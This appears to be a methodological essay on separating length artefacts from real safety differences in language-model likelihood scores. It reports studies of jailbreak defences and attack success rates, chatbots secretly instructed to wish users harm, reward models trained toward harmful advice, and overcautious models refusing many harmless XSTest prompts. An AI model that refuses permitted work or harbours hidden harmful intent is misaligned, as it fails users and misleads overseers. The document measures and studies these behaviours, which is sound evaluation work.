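SafeDPO also fully or partly refused 12.4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, while none of the methods Kim and colleagues compared it with refused more than 4%. A margin between safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests would not have revealed this, because it doesn't measure how the model answers harmless prompts.

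## How can a length artefact be detected?

A difference between two safety scores is a length artefact if it would disappear if the answers were the same length but otherwise unchanged. Most checks for this need only texts and scores that a researcher already has. Each check misses different artefacts, so a result is more credible if it passes several.

### Tabulating the two sides

The easiest check is to compare the length of the safe and unsafe answers, and how often they hedge, before scoring them. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, controlled for both when building their data. To test whether a reward model that learns to prefer harmful advice in one domain also prefers it in others, they needed harmful and sound answers that differed in little else. They set the length and density of hedging for each batch independently of which answers were harmful,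 and report that the harmful and sound answers were balanced. A language model wrote the two kinds of answer in separate passes so that it would not write them as deliberate contrasts. A different model wrote the 799 test pairs, in case the reward model had only learned the first model's style.

A table covers only the features that someone thought to count. Puri and Prakash also made control pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was preferred. When they read these pairs, they noticed that the politer answers tended to be less specific. One recommended water and breaks for headaches but left out caffeine withdrawal and eye strain, which the other answer mentioned. This difference in specificity may be partly why a reward model trained on the control pairs preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from none.

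Software can look for features that nobody listed in advance. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data into recurring patterns, on the differences between answers in 27,734 pairs. A language model then described each pattern, and 18 of the 32 descriptions held up on new examples. With length and the other patterns held constant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were about six percentage points less likely than people to favour answers that fulfilled harmful requests. Such a leaning matters to anyone who uses a judge model to check a likelihood score.

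However, the 32 patterns predicted GPT-5.1's choices only modestly, with an AUROC (the share of pairs ranked correctly) of 0.61. Features from a network trained on the judge's own choices reached 0.81, but few of them had a description that proved accurate. The features people can name may therefore explain only part of a score.

Even with balanced pairs, a margin may not reflect behaviour. Puri and Prakash trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO to prefer harmful medical or financial advice. The share of test pairs in which the harmful answer had the higher token mean rose from 24.8% to 66.8% with medical data and 71.2% with financial data. But a judge found no misaligned answers among 800 that DPO-trained models wrote to broad, open-ended questions. Supervised training on the harmful answers raised the share only to between 54% and 56%, but 1.2% to 8% of those models' answers were misaligned.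 The open-ended questions differed from the advice questions in the pairs, which may explain some of the mismatch.

### Regressing length out

If the lengths do differ, a researcher can fit a line that predicts each score $s_i$ from the answer's length $n_i$, and keep only what the line doesn't predict:

$$e_i = s_i - (a + b\,n_i).$$

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* tests whether a base model can tell which hidden instruction a chatbot received, such as to love owls or to secretly wish the user harm. It computes the log-likelihood of each answer after two different descriptions of the assistant and subtracts one from the other. The answer is the same both times, so the difference doesn't automatically favour short answers. But it is still a sum over tokens, so it tends to be further from zero for longer answers, and some of the chatbots wrote longer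 answers than others.

In seven of eight comparisons, regressing out length changed the AUROC for a single answer by at most 0.01. With 30 answers combined, the AUROC for telling a secretly harmful chatbot from one with no hidden instruction fell from 0.94 to 0.93. The largest change among these seven with 30 answers was an increase from 0.84 to 0.89, for telling owl lovers from eagle lovers by the number sequences they wrote. In the eighth comparison, between the text answers of an owl lover and those of a chatbot with no hidden instruction, the AUROC for a single answer fell from 0.88 to 0.81, so length accounted for about a fifth of the advantage over guessing.

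The study uses the uncorrected scores for its main results, on the grounds that the method isn't given information about which chatbot writes longer answers, so length is legitimate evidence. This is reasonable for identifying the source of a text, but not for scoring safety, because length alone doesn't make an answer less safe.

A straight line assumes that every extra token changes the score by the same amount. A flexible curve avoids this assumption but can still hide large effects if it treats all prompts alike. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction of this kind on five reward models. Over all AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models had a negative correlation after the correction, and for three of them it was stronger than the correlation before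 the correction. On a set of mathematics problems, all five had a positive correlation after the correction. Researchers should therefore also check the correlation within prompts.

Regression also can't correct for a difference in how predictable two texts are. Model A, the invented model that complies 90% of the time, has a 12-token refusal and a margin of $-2.2 + 0.5n$ against a compliant answer of $n$ tokens. A regression of the margin on the difference in length, $n - 12$, fits perfectly and predicts a margin of +3.8 for answers of equal length, which still favours refusal.

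The method fails altogether if every refusal in the data has 15 tokens and every harmful answer has 300. Length and safety then vary together, so a regression that removes the effect of length also removes the effect of safety.

### Keeping only pairs of similar length

Matching answers by length needs no assumption about the shape of the relationship between length and score. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with copies from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless but alarming-sounding questions in six languages, and a judge model picked the more helpful answer. For most of the models, the copy won more often in other languages than in English, which suggests that safety training reduces helpfulness more for non-English speakers.

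Length could also distort these win rates, even though they are not based on likelihoods, because judges often favour longer answers. A researcher could check by keeping only the questions that both versions answered at similar length and comparing the languages again. If the disparity remained, length alone could not explain it.

If matching answers on length or controlling for length by regression shrank the disparity, the part that disappeared would not necessarily be bias. When both versions of a model answered the question, the judge's choice depended mostly on how usable and complete the answers were. An answer that leaves out useful steps is often shorter for that reason, so both methods would remove some of the loss that the researchers wanted to measure.

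Matching answers by length also discards data, and the remaining pairs may not be typical. In safety data, they might consist of long explanatory refusals and unusually short harmful answers. The equal-length protocol for looped models kept every prompt by shortening the answers, but this can remove the harmful part.

### Padding a refusal

A researcher can also change the length directly by adding a sentence to a refusal without changing its content, then scoring the longer version. For example, the researcher could add "Thank you for your message, and have a good day" to "I can't help with that."

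Model B, the invented model that usually refuses, assigns its 20-token refusal a log-likelihood of −24.1. Suppose the refusal gains a ten-token ending with a log-likelihood of −0.2 nats per token. The summed score worsens to −26.1 while the token mean improves from −1.21 to −0.87, even though the refusal is no safer or less safe than before.

The change in score depends on the padding's wording as well as its length. If the model normally stops after a refusal, even a short, ordinary ending will be very improbable. It is therefore better to try several endings, and to pad the harmful answers too. If the ranking of two models reverses under some endings, it is too fragile to support a conclusion about safety.

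Zhang and colleagues made a comparison that is close to a padding test. A fixed refusal with an explanation had a lower average loss per token than one without, and it produced a smaller gradient in the model's output layer, with a norm of 26.2 instead of 58.6. But an explanation adds content as well as length, and the researchers caution that their measurements don't separate the effects of length, relevance to the prompt and how natural the text is to the model.

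### Crossing many refusals with many requests

A score based on a single refusal can rise because the model has learned that sentence. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. It learned both in much the same way, reproducing either one almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even in response to new harmful requests.

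Scoring many refusals after many requests can distinguish a model that has learned one refusal sentence from one that refuses more often in general. If only the refusal rate rises, the total log-likelihood of every wording increases by the same number of nats. If the model has learned one sentence, the log-likelihood of that sentence increases and that of the others may decrease.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, used this design to compare defences against jailbreaks, including distributional adversarial training (DAT), which trains a model to give fixed refusals to attack prompts. Their own method, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), lets the model respond to an attack prompt, then moves the model's predictions at each token towards those that a frozen copy makes when given the plain request.

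Their bank of texts contained four groups:

- the trained model's own most frequent refusals, one or two strings per model;
- the most frequent refusals of the other models;
- 24 generic refusals that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote without seeing any request;
- harmful answers from the original model.

They scored every refusal after each of 26 harmful requests, but scored each harmful answer only after the request it answered. They averaged over at most the first 16 tokens to keep short and long texts comparable. The table gives the change from the original model in nats per token.

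| Model | Own refusals | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Qwen, ASD | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 | −0.83 |
| Llama, DAT | +2.78 | −6.18 | −9.60 | −23.3 |
| Llama, ASD | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.26 |

DAT made each model's own refusals more probable and all the others much less probable. ASD made all three groups more probable. The sampled answers were consistent with this. Among 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests, the DAT version of Qwen gave the same answer 99.66% of the time, while the most common answer from the ASD version made up 0.01%.

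A margin would not have shown this difference. For Qwen, the margin between generic refusals and harmful answers rose by 60.3 nats per token with DAT and by only 1.6 with ASD, which makes DAT look far safer even though it made the generic refusals much less probable. At least one attack succeeded on 44% of harmful requests with DAT, compared with 14% with ASD. However, the attacks used altered prompts, while the margins come from plain requests. When the researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each plain request, both models gave a harmful answer to 1% of the requests.

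A crossed bank doesn't give a refusal rate, and this one contained no harmless requests. The ASD version of Qwen helped with only 31.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 50.0% for the DAT version and 84.0% for the original model. Also scoring the same refusals after harmless requests might have revealed this excessive caution.

The first column is also the least reliable because it is based on so few strings, and each model comes from a single training run. The original models wrote the harmful answers, so fine-tuning could lower the probability of those answers without making the model safer. However, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found the same ranking when they scored the first 4, 8 or 32 tokens instead of 16.

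### What fixed test data cannot reveal

A developer who finds a length bias in a reward may correct it and train a new model. Lamparth and colleagues proved a limit on how anyone can check the result. They distinguish four main outcomes:

- The model improves, and no other unwanted feature changes.
- The model improves, but another unwanted feature, such as overconfidence, changes too.
- Another unwanted feature changes, and the model doesn't improve.
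- The model gets worse, although no other unwanted feature changes.

They constructed a case in which the same reward, correction and fixed test data can lead to any of the four outcomes, depending only on the reference model. Every score on the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the researcher knows the true quality of each test answer. The researcher therefore cannot use such scores to determine whether a bias has gone or has moved elsewhere.

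In the earlier example with rewards for length and confidence, removing the reward for length made the model more or less confident depending on how the two features were correlated in the reference model's answers. The fixed test answers may not have the same correlation, so they can't show whether confidence will rise or fall.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum of the objective with a KL penalty. The proof uses normally distributed features and rewards that depend on them linearly. The theorem shows that scores on fixed data can fail in this way, but not how often they do. It covers corrections used in training, so it doesn't apply when someone only corrects the scores of a finished model.

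A second theorem gives sufficient conditions for telling the outcomes apart by comparing answers from models trained with and without the correction. The conditions are that the researcher measures the answers' true quality and every relevant unwanted feature, and that no feature duplicates the others. The theorem is true almost by definition, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by changes in these same quantities, but it is useful as a checklist. They recommend testing a correction with at least two reference models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), though a clean result would not rule out problems with features that were not tracked.

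They suggest including sycophancy because a length penalty could encourage models to endorse the user. In 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users whom others had judged at fault, answers that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. However, their experiment with such a penalty found no significant change in sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included all the evidence on their checklist. Twelve showed an improvement in the trained model's own answers, but without enough data on other features to rule out a new bias.

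### A worked protocol

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on customer-service transcripts, and a researcher wants to know whether it still refuses harmful requests. She has 400 requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. After fine-tuning, the average summed margin falls from 140 to 120 nats.

She starts by tabulating the answers. The refusals average 25 tokens and the harmful answers average 280. If fine-tuning raised the log-probability of each token in the harmful answers by just 0.07 nats, this would account for almost the whole drop.

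She then regresses the change in margin on the difference in length. The fitted line predicts a change of −1.1 nats for answers of equal length, with a 95% interval from −4 to +2. But every pair differs by at least 100 tokens, so this is an extrapolation. To test it, she writes refusals as long as the harmful answers for 60 of the requests. On these pairs, the margin changes by −3 nats, with an interval from −9 to +3. Both results suggest that most of the original drop came from length, but neither rules out a small loss of safety.

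Next, she adds "Is there anything else I can help you with today?" to the original refusals. The margin now falls by 14 nats instead of 20, because fine-tuning has made this ending more probable. She also scores 20 refusal wordings after 50 of the requests. The three that sound like the company's transcripts have become more probable, and the other 17 less probable. These tests show that the model's style has changed, but they don't measure its refusal rate.

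To find it, she has to sample answers, using the settings that customers will use. To estimate a refusal rate $p$ within five percentage points at 95% confidence, she needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

independent answers. This is 385 in the worst case, when $p$ is 50%, and 139 when $p$ is 90%. Estimating the difference between two models equally precisely takes up to 769 answers from each, if the two samples are independent.

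Repeated answers to the same request give less information than answers to new ones. If answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, drawing ten per request multiplies the number of answers she needs by $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$. She therefore adds requests until she has 769, and draws one answer to each from both models. A judge model labels the answers, and she checks 100 of the labels by hand, since a larger sample of answers wouldn't correct a biased judge. She also records the answers' length and hedging, and samples answers to harmless requests to check for needless refusals.

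The original model refuses 91% of the harmful requests and the fine-tuned model refuses 84%. The 95% interval for this seven-point drop is roughly four to ten points, so the model has become less safe. In log-odds, the drop is 0.66 nats, about one thirtieth of the fall in the margin.
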